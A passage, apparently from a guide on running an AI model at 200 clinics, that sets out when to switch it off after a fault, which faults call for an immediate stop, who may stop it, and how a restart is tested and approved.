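or about 3.3 per cent. Below that rate, the integrator should keep the assistant running while it restores the last good version or sends the affected kind of request to staff. A better fallback lowers the threshold. If a list of danger signs on the form cut the outage delays to 1,000 a day, switching off would be the better choice at 0.5 per cent, the rate this fault has already reached.

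Some faults justify an immediate stop without any calculation, such as when the assistant sends one patient's details to another, an outsider gains control of a connector, or logging stops. If the fault lies in a single connector, disconnecting it may be enough.

The engineer on duty needs the authority to stop the assistant at all 200 clinics without the chief executive's approval, and each clinic's manager needs the same authority for that clinic. Before restarting the assistant, the integrator has to find the cause, retest every claim that the repair could affect and run the assistant at five clinics for a day. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should approve the restart.
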